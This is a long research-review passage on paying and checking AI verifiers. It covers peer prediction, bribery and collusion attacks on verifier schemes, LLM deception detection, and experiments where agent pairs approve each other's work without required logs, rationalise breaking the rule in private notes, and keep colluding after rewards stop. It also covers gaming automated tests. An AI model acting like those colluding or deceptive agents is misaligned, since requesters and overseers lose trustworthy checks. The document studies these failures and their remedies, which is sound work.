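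If most verifiers collude, all three properties fail, because each assumes that peers' reports reflect real checks. Verifiers who all report "dishonest" without checking earn 7.40 per stage, compared with an average profit of 0.28 for honest ones. An honest verifier that finds honest work loses 1.41 against such peers, so it would do better to leave. Collusion can start with a small minority, because once about 5% of a verifier's peers always report "dishonest", the verifier earns more by joining them than by checking. Sealing the reports doesn't help, since colluders already know what the others will report.

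Bribery also remains possible. If a verifier finds a dishonest stage but reports "honest" while its peers tell the truth, it expects to lose about 3.2 times the cost of re-running a stage. At 5 tokens per re-run, a promise of slightly more than 16 tokens would cover this loss. If all the verifiers accept, the table rewards them for agreeing on "honest", so a contributor could make the promise conditional, as in the P + epsilon attack, and pay nothing.

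A requester with its own trusted record of the flags could expose verifiers who call everything dishonest, because half the stages should carry a flag. But Zhao and colleagues designed the scheme for networks with no such trusted party. Even a complete record would not expose bribed verifiers who report the flags correctly and lie only about dishonest work. A trusted party would have to re-check some of the work they approved to catch them.

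## Laboratory tests of peer prediction with people and language models

Most comparison payments allow both an honest equilibrium and a lazy one, and a proof cannot show which one participants will choose. Experimenters can test this by giving people or models private information, paying or scoring their reports under a known rule, and comparing the reports with that information.

### The trick-or-treat game

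*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule. Groups of three or four workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played children collecting sweets at a house. The house was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown could not check, so he paid each player according to how their claim compared with the other players' claims. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each earned a dollar plus their average payment per round.

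In the first version, the clown compared each player's claim with one other player's. A match on M&M's paid $1.50, a match on gummy bears $1.20, and a mismatch 10 or 30 cents. Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule and pays an average of 91 cents a round, but players get $1.50 a round if they all always claim M&M's. The later versions tried to make it harder or less profitable for players to coordinate in this way.

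| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Pay for an agreed, uninformative pattern | Games that ended in such a pattern | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A match on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 | About 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| 2. Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| 3. Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
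| 4. Identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The payment table and the record of past claims were enough for the players to coordinate without a private channel. In the second version neither sweet paid more, so they settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common (55% of sweets). Some said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

Removing the profitable agreements did not make most players honest. Only 16% to 20% of players in the third and fourth versions were honest throughout. In the third, more than half made claims almost at random, perhaps because they could not work out the more complicated payment table. In the fourth, about a quarter claimed M&M's every time by the end, although a group that did this earned less than a third of what an honest group would.

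In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic reporting. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of payment, since these players also had no group to watch. The result also doesn't support paying verifiers a flat fee, because the players already had the sweet they were reporting on, whereas a verifier has to spend 5 tokens to learn anything. Under a flat fee, a verifier could skip the check and keep those tokens.

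The experiment used an older rule that scores one task at a time. The multi-task rule would have removed the temptation in the first two versions. With these sweets, honest players match 63% of the time at the same house and 50.5% of the time at unrelated houses, so they would earn 0.125 units a round, while players who always claim M&M's would earn nothing. But the fourth version had made honesty pay much better than identical claims, and still no group settled on honesty. Fixed groups may have made coordination easier, and Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest shuffling the players each round in future tests.

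### Students grading one another

*Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016), a thesis supervised by Boi Faltings at the Swiss university EPFL, describes a test in which honest reporting takes effort. Students on an artificial intelligence course corrected one another's quiz answers for bonus points, using the official solutions as a guide. Teaching assistants had corrected the same quizzes, and their corrections served as the ground truth.

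Each student worked under one of three payment rules, and the groups swapped rules between quizzes.

- A flat reward paid the maximum to everyone who took part.
- Output agreement paid the full amount for a question if a chosen peer gave the same grade.
- The *robust peer truth serum* also paid for a match, but divided the payment by how common the grade was. If everyone gave the same grade, each student got half of the question's nominal maximum. A match on a grade that made up only a fifth of all reports paid two and a half times that maximum, subject to a cap on the total.

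On the third quiz, students under the truth serum gave wrong grades 6.9% of the time, compared with 10.5% under output agreement and 12.0% under the flat reward. The differences on the first two quizzes were not statistically significant. Each student graded only four partial solutions on each of those quizzes, and Radanovic raised the number to ten for the third.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The groups had 16, 16 and 14 students, and participation was voluntary. The p-values for the truth serum's advantage were 0.026 and 0.0497, and neither meets the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three comparisons between the rules would require. Each rule also had a different group of students on that quiz, so one group may have contained better graders. The experiment did not test whether students would coordinate if they used the rule for longer.

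Other studies offer some support. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian Truth Serum determined their reward, although nobody could verify the admissions. Radanovic cites a test in which people screened job applications more accurately when their pay depended on agreeing with a human resources expert, but that design is closer to a trusted check than to peer prediction.

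In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes used a much larger dataset of three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX to simulate how much payments would vary and what would happen if students coordinated on uninformative cues. The students had graded without these payments, so we cannot tell from the data how they would have reacted to them.

### Scoring reviews written as text

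A useful review of a patch explains what is wrong with it, and a yes-or-no verdict omits most of that explanation. Applying peer prediction to written reviews requires the probability of one review given another, which nobody can tabulate in advance. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate it.

1. One model rewrites both reviews in a standard format, to remove differences of style and passages that only summarize the work.
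2. A second model receives the first review and a request to write what another reviewer would say.
3. The program feeds it the actual second review, word by word, and records how probable the model considered each word. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of the whole text's probability.

This is the forecast-scoring method of Miller and colleagues with a language model as the forecaster. In a variant, the forecasting model also sees the abstract of the paper under review. A review that only paraphrases the abstract then doesn't improve the forecast, so the reviewer earns nothing extra.

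Lu and colleagues tried this on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted in 2020 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. The average score fell when they swapped in a review of something else or deleted every other sentence. On the conference data, it also fell when they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The score changes roughly followed a normal curve, so their averages and spreads can be used to estimate how often the replacement would score higher than the human original.

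| Human review replaced by | Average drop, basic version | Replacement scores higher | Average drop, with abstract | Replacement scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 points | 30% | 9.2 points | 26% |
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 points | 44% | 5.4 points | 36% |

A single score is therefore an unreliable measure of a single review, and incentives depend on the average over many reviews. To pay a reviewer 5 tokens more on average for original work than for a GPT-4 text, the version with the abstract must pay about 0.9 tokens per point. The difference in pay would then have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, compared with 35 in the basic version. Both are well below the 77-token gains and losses under the multi-task rule.

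Nobody in this test was paid or tried to raise a score, and Lu and colleagues list sophisticated manipulation as unstudied. They also assume that a human review from 2020 is better than one by GPT-4. The method measures how well a review predicts what a human reviewer wrote, so a stronger model that anticipates the usual objections should score well, even if its operator has not read the paper.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses a similar score to rank language models. The score measures how much information a model's reviews of ICLR papers share with human reviews, without treating the human reviews as correct.

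### Language models that predict one another's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to models' answers to questions. Each comparison involves three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer receives a score, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target's answer is. The expert makes this estimate twice, with and without the source's answer in view, after seeing example answers to three other questions. The source's score is the gain in log-probability:

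log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 1% without seeing the source's answer and 4% after seeing it, the source earns log 4, or about 1.39. If the source's answer misleads the expert and the probability drops to 0.5%, the source loses about 0.69. Every model takes a turn as source and as target.

The first of the paper's two theorems, adapted from an earlier result, assumes that all participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of answers is (a shared *prior*). Under this assumption, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The average score equals the mutual information between two answers, so the data-processing inequality applies. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses the determinant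 mechanism to provide a related guarantee when the peer is honest.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. It requires that participants and experts come independently from the same population, and it limits both how strongly two answers can depend on each other (*I*₀) and how far two agents' probabilities for one answer can differ (*L*₀). Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if the numbers of participants and of experts are each at least

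(16*K*/ε) · log(*K*/ε + |*A*|/δ), where *K* = *I*₀ + *L*₀.

Here ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, with both limits set to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The formula divides by ε, but a step in the proof divides by ε², which would raise both numbers above 7,000. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the printed formula gives 1.6 million. The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the guarantee does not cover their results.

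### Training and testing with a weak expert

Qiu and colleagues ran the experiments with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

In the training experiment, the researchers first made Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers to the same questions, teaching it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, one of them instructed to deceive, and a model with 135 million parameters was the only expert. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than ranking the pairs by a model judge's ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

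Qiu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the score withstands optimization. The experiment is only a mild test of that, because the model learned from a fixed set of pairs and could not try new answers to see how they scored. Three of the four copies that wrote the answers were also honest. An operator who keeps adjusting a model to earn more tokens would search much harder for weaknesses.

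To test whether the score could detect deception, Qiu and colleagues asked some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but very convincing answers. Model judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it improved as the size gap widened. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert cannot solve the problem alone and has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more. The trend also appeared with Llama 2 models, one of which had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback instead of being prompted to deceive.

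Larger experts were not always more reliable, however, so a requester could not choose one by its size. In pairwise tests, a Qwen2.5 expert with 7 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the participant model, and in about 74% on average across all six. The 3-billion-parameter version did so in 44% to 70% of cases, about 58% on average, and the half-billion version averaged about 73%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying candidate experts on tasks with known answers.

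That advice matters because a score can detect deliberate deception and still fail to identify correct answers. The next table gives the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers from ordinary models.

| Parameters of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

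Such correlations tend to be low because each answer is either right or wrong, but their sign still matters. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores, and an ordinary judge of that size would have been more useful to the requester. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores by domain, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

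The extra computing is modest. Evaluating two 8-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter expert took roughly 2 to 8 seconds of processor time per question, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for a judge rating one model. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, so large panels would need much more computing.

### When deceivers are the majority

A score based on mutual prediction might reward answers merely for resembling the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested for this by using participants from different model families and balancing the numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Weaker experts again detected deception better.

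They also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama. With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher than deceivers when there was one deceiver, but lower when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. Even then, a deceiver that switched to honesty on its own would generally have raised its score. This is better than the theory of lazy equilibria would suggest, but it comes from one expert and one participant model.

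Each deceiver in these tests was separately instructed to give a false answer, and none was trying to match the others. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion, and a variant of the file-hash scheme shows why. Suppose every participant adds the same ten digits, calculated from the question, to its answer. The expert could not guess the digits beforehand but could copy them from the source's answer. If it copied them perfectly, each participant would gain about 23 points (the natural logarithm of ten billion) for digits that carry no information about the correct answer.

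### Deliberate attempts to raise the score

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, show a language model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source, such as the same document, instead of doing long probability calculations. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model recognizes plus the share of different-source pairs that it rejects, minus one. A model that recognizes 80% of the first and rejects 70% of the second gives a score of 0.5, and one that guesses gives zero. The score estimates the same quantity as the multi-task payment.

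Robertson and Koyejo tested the method in ten domains, then rewrote responses with four strategies meant to fool the evaluator. Under these attacks, the score ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair containing a bad one 70% to 77% of the time. Judges that rated quality directly did so 54% to 67% of the time, where 50% is chance. The same language model was therefore harder to fool when it scored shared information than when it rated quality. They warn that the protection can fail if agents add "shared but unhelpful overlap", and the ten digits would be an example of this.

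*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest retest so far. It compared these methods on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, using altered versions of the texts. Six of the alterations remove information from a text. Six others are meant to raise its score without adding information, for instance by rewriting it in a particular style, appending empty sentences, or making every claim more extreme. Model judges agreed best with human ratings, but this second group of alterations easily manipulated their scores. The methods based on mutual information were harder to manipulate, and a new one that compares texts statement by statement was the most robust overall.

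This supports the earlier findings but is not an independent replication, since three of the five authors also worked on the 2024 paper. A method passes a manipulation test if its score does not rise by a statistically significant amount, so a small rise can go unnoticed. The alterations were fixed in advance, and no agent searched for new ones or was paid for finding them. Each test altered only one of the two texts being compared, so none covered two authors manipulating together.

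Honest participants can also share a mistake. Lu and colleagues mention the well-known example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, and their answers predict one another well. Someone who knows that the capital is Harrisburg matches few of them. One remedy is to ask participants to forecast one another's answers, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does, and then to choose the answer that is more popular than forecast. People who know about Harrisburg usually expect to be outnumbered, while those who say yes expect little disagreement. The language-model experiments described here did not collect such forecasts.

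## Experiments in which language models check each other's work

In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, some models deceived because the researchers told them to. In more recent experiments, pairs of language models that reviewed each other's work over many rounds started approving it without the required evidence, although nobody told them to.

### Ten rounds of mutual checking

Most of this work uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed for *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has the same steps.

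1. Each agent solves its own task with software tools, for example by looking for a bug in a program or searching a database. The system keeps a raw log of everything the agent did with the tools.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, with nothing left out or summarized.
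4. Both agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. Each correct verdict adds 10 points to a reward that they share.
5. Each agent writes a private note about why the episode earned what it did, and can reread it later.

The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but five messages hold only 1,000 in total. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule permits only rejection. Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept anyway. *PROVE*, a follow-up study by Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), reports that this happened at least once in 93.6% of interactions across ten models. It never happened in the first episode.

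Luo and colleagues also recomputed the results for each model on ten of the original 50 task sequences.

| Model | Collusive episodes | Interactions with at least one | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
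| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

### Why blind acceptance pays

An agent that follows the rule usually receives feedback that its verdict was wrong. If the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it without checking earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3.

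A designer might respond by penalizing anyone who accepts bad work. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. Accepting then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns 1 − 2*p*. Rejecting pays better only if

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87, the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 times the value of a correct verdict. It has to exceed 36 times that value if agents are right 95% of the time, and 196 times if they are right 99% of the time. The temptation to approve unseen work therefore grows as agents become more competent. The verifier's dilemma has a similar cause, since checks rarely find errors when most work is good, but in this game the agents have no way to check.

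The results from the ten models support this only weakly. The correlation between how many tasks a model solved and how often it colluded is about 0.46, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the weakest at the tasks but colluded most.

The agents' private notes show how they come to break the rule. After three episodes, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." In the trajectories that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

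The agents in this game earn points rather than tokens with a market value, and the points exist only as text in their instructions and feedback. The agents have no deposit to lose, and nobody selects the ones that earn the most. The game therefore shows how models react to written feedback, which is weaker evidence of what their operators would do for money. But if a real scheme scored verdicts this way, an operator comparing two verifiers would have the same reason to prefer the one that accepts work without checking it.

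### Training reviewers to insist on the evidence

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate score that depends on whether the evidence arrived, and they left the game and its feedback unchanged.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores higher whatever *p* is, so the designer does not need to tune a penalty. Rejecting everything is not the best strategy, because an agent that has the log earns more by judging correctly than by refusing to judge. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and looking for at least 99% of them in the other agent's messages.

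The method, called PROVE, scores every step an agent takes. A message gets the average of the two agents' verdict scores, because it affects what each of them can verify. A private note gets the score of the agent's next verdict. Steps that solve the agent's own task get 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training compares each step with the same step in other attempts at the same tasks and reinforces the steps that scored better. Training used 192 interactions of six episodes each.

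On ten task sequences not used in training, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Individual agents accepted work without the log in 5.5% of verdicts, down from 72.5%. They solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a 5.2-point loss to a 4.0-point gain, so there was no detectable harm, but a modest loss remains possible. Scoring the agents' own tasks during training seems to matter. After four rounds, a version without those scores solved 80.8% of tasks at the six-episode length, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

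The trained model also rarely colluded when the rule was paraphrased or when messages were limited to 100 or 400 characters. It did so in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model.

In an open market, a verifier will often face partners without this training, so Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0%, about as often as it would have with another untrained agent. One trained reviewer can thus block most mutual approvals.

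Trained agents still noticed the discouraging feedback. After a rejection that the game marked as wrong, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. They acted on such notes only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

Luo and colleagues tested one model in one two-player game and left open whether the training carries over to other rules. The method also needs a program outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence arrived. Such a program could check a rule like "approve the patch only after the tests pass", but not a rule that the patch must be readable.

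Operators would also have to want the training, and those whose income depended on the game's score would choose the untrained model. Under the game's scoring, untrained agents gave 129 correct verdicts out of 200, averaging about 6.5 points per verdict, while trained agents gave 35, averaging about 1.8.

### What an approval is worth

An agent has good grounds to believe that work is correct if its partner is right almost nine times in ten and it has read a sensible summary of the work. Accepting the work may then be reasonable, and "collusion" may be the wrong word. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from the rules for an advantage at others' expense, and lists distinguishing it from useful cooperation as an open problem. Shi and colleagues' measure doesn't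 require any agreement between the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined 45 pairs that had begun to collude in a version of the game, and found that only nine had started with an explicit agreement.

However, the instructions told agents to maximize their reward while complying with the rule, so the agents did break an explicit condition. More importantly, a requester pays for a check to learn something new. It may already know that 87% of the work is good, and it could approve everything itself for free. Converting the percentages that Luo and colleagues report into counts shows how much the verdicts revealed.

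| | Faulty answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Log cannot arrive, untrained agents | 21 of 26 | 124 of 174 |
| Log cannot arrive, trained agents | 1 of 26 | 10 of 174 |
| Log can arrive, untrained agents | 18 of 26 | 169 of 174 |
| Log can arrive, trained agents | 15 of 28 | 159 of 172 |

When the log could not arrive, untrained agents accepted 81% of faulty answers and 71% of correct ones. Each acceptance may have been reasonable, but the check had lost its value because the agents' approval was no evidence of quality.

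But the trained agents' verdicts were hardly more useful, because the agents rejected nearly everything. Paying according to those verdicts would have protected the requester but denied honest contributors payment for 164 of the 174 correct answers.

The last two rows come from games in which the agents could send the whole log. Both versions approved most correct answers in these games. Trained agents caught 13 of 28 faulty answers and untrained agents caught 8 of 26, a much smaller gain than the fall in collusion from 65.0% to 1.0% might suggest. When the complete log could have arrived but didn't, untrained agents accepted 95% of the time and trained agents 80%. Some of these acceptances followed a log that had arrived in a format the program did not recognize, but a more lenient check lowers the trained agents' rate only to 75%.

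An untrained agent also made bad judgements when it had the evidence. It received the complete log for each of 100 answers and accepted 92 of them, including 11 that were wrong.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono tested what stops collusion once it has started, using a shorter game with two rounds of messages and only code-checking tasks. The test used 15 pairs per model, and the models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Cahyono saved each pair's memory after its second mutual acceptance, then restarted the pair from that point several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

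| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
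| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude. The reward is therefore needed to start collusion in this game, but the agents' memory is enough to sustain it.

The penalty should have worked if the agents were maximizing points. Without it, blind acceptance earns 10(2*p* − 1) points more than rejection. This difference is at most 10, so a guaranteed penalty of 10 makes rejecting at least as good for any *p*. Yet DeepSeek and Gemini hardly reacted, and GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour consistently only when a message explained what it had done wrong. The agents had only four episodes to adjust, but the result fits a warning in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) that language models are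 sensitive to prompts and may not respond to a rule tuned for a perfectly rational opponent.

Losing points also differs from losing a deposit. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a scheme in which agents post "honesty deposits", and an agent that proves collusion receives the deposits of the agents it reports. Cahyono's agents had no comparable deposit to lose and no comparable reward for reporting a partner.

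Deleting past messages ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting the private notes made little difference in any of the three models, so the notes may help collusion start but not be needed to sustain it. Shi and colleagues had also found that agents colluded less when they could see less of their history. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono let agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. They colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, they kept colluding at a rate of 72%. Limiting memory this way would hinder agents that need their history to do long jobs.

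Replacing one member of a pair was less effective than deleting both memories. With the reward off, the new agent never accepted without the log, but its experienced partner still did so in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward on, collusion usually returned. Among pairs with one experienced member, it resumed within five episodes in 13 of 15 for Gemini and 15 of 30 for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 4 of 15 and 2 of 15 when both members were new. All DeepSeek pairs colluded again, whether one or both members were new. A network that removes one dishonest verifier from a panel could face the same problem if the others keep their habits and the payments stay the same.

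Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective change. Cahyono planted errors in Bob's work and told the agents that complete logs would now fit. Alice still had her memory of collusion but accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces across the three models. The test included only faulty work, so it doesn't show whether she would have approved correct work.

Other tests suggest that the agents had dropped one unworkable rule without becoming generally dishonest. Colluding GPT-6-Luna agents had 60 opportunities to lie to an auditor to protect their partner and never did. They also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of faulty work that the partner had admitted might be wrong. Cahyono therefore regards starting to collude as a reasonable adaptation, and thinks the real problem is that the agents keep colluding after the reward has stopped.

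The results may overstate that persistence, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes. The persistence also varies with the task. In a small test with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after learning that the reward had stopped.

### Teams in which nobody owns the check

Agents in a larger team can each do their own part properly while nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The agents' main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the results show which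 goal the agents favoured. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict how its teams would behave on another.

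Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and record what the agents did. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, or to attempt a repair when they saw it missing patients. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points. The difference shrank to 4 points once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

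This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested remedies that are especially relevant to schemes that rely on reviewers. They tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. The following changes did more in the sepsis task.

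| Change to the team | Gain over the ordinary team, in points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 |
| One programmer named as safety lead, with authority to change any file | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24 |

The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the recommender task, where it recovered 8.5 points of single agents' 12.4-point lead. The safety lead alone recovered only 1.5 points. The study covers only Claude models, and no agent earned anything for working or checking, so the agents were not free-riding for profit. Still, the study suggests that a requester who adds reviewers with narrow duties may have no one checking the finished product.

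*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested private communication between agents by giving two members of a team a secret channel without asking them to collude. The pair gained an advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models, but chance alone would produce an advantage in about half the models, and the researchers could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

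Naming one agent as the checker brings back the question of how to pay it. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes code together with a second model that audits it. Their analysis finds the same kind of mixed equilibrium as in the deposit schemes, where a harsher penalty for the coder only leads to fewer audits. They therefore use an algorithm that adjusts both models' rewards throughout training, according to how well the outcomes serve the requester. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this reduced plausible but wrong solutions to programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. The rewards depended on whether each solution was correct, which a programming benchmark can establish but a requester often cannot.

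## Experiments on agents that game automated checkers

A requester can avoid paying a verifier by checking work with software, such as a test suite, a benchmark or a language model judge. A test suite has no incentive to skip checks, so the verifier's dilemma disappears. But software measures only part of what the requester wants, and contributors can learn to satisfy the measure without doing the rest.

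### Paying for the part that tests measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this problem. An agent divides its effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, paying more for results on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a contributor spends *t* hours of computing on getting a patch through the tests and *m* hours on making it maintainable, so that others can easily read and change it later. The tests measure *t* perfectly and *m* not at all. The contributor's cost, in tokens, is

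*t*²/2 + *m*²/2 + *tm*/2 − 6*t* − 6*m*.

The last two terms represent a willingness to do some of both kinds of work without extra pay, which a model might have from its training. The *tm* term makes each kind more costly as the other increases. If the requester pays a flat fee plus a bonus of α tokens per hour of measured work, the contributor does best with *t* = 4 + 4α/3 and *m* = 4 − 2α/3. The table assumes that an hour on the tests is worth 6 tokens to the requester and an hour on maintainability 15.

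| Bonus per hour | Hours on tests | Hours on maintainability | Value of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 84 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 78 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 |

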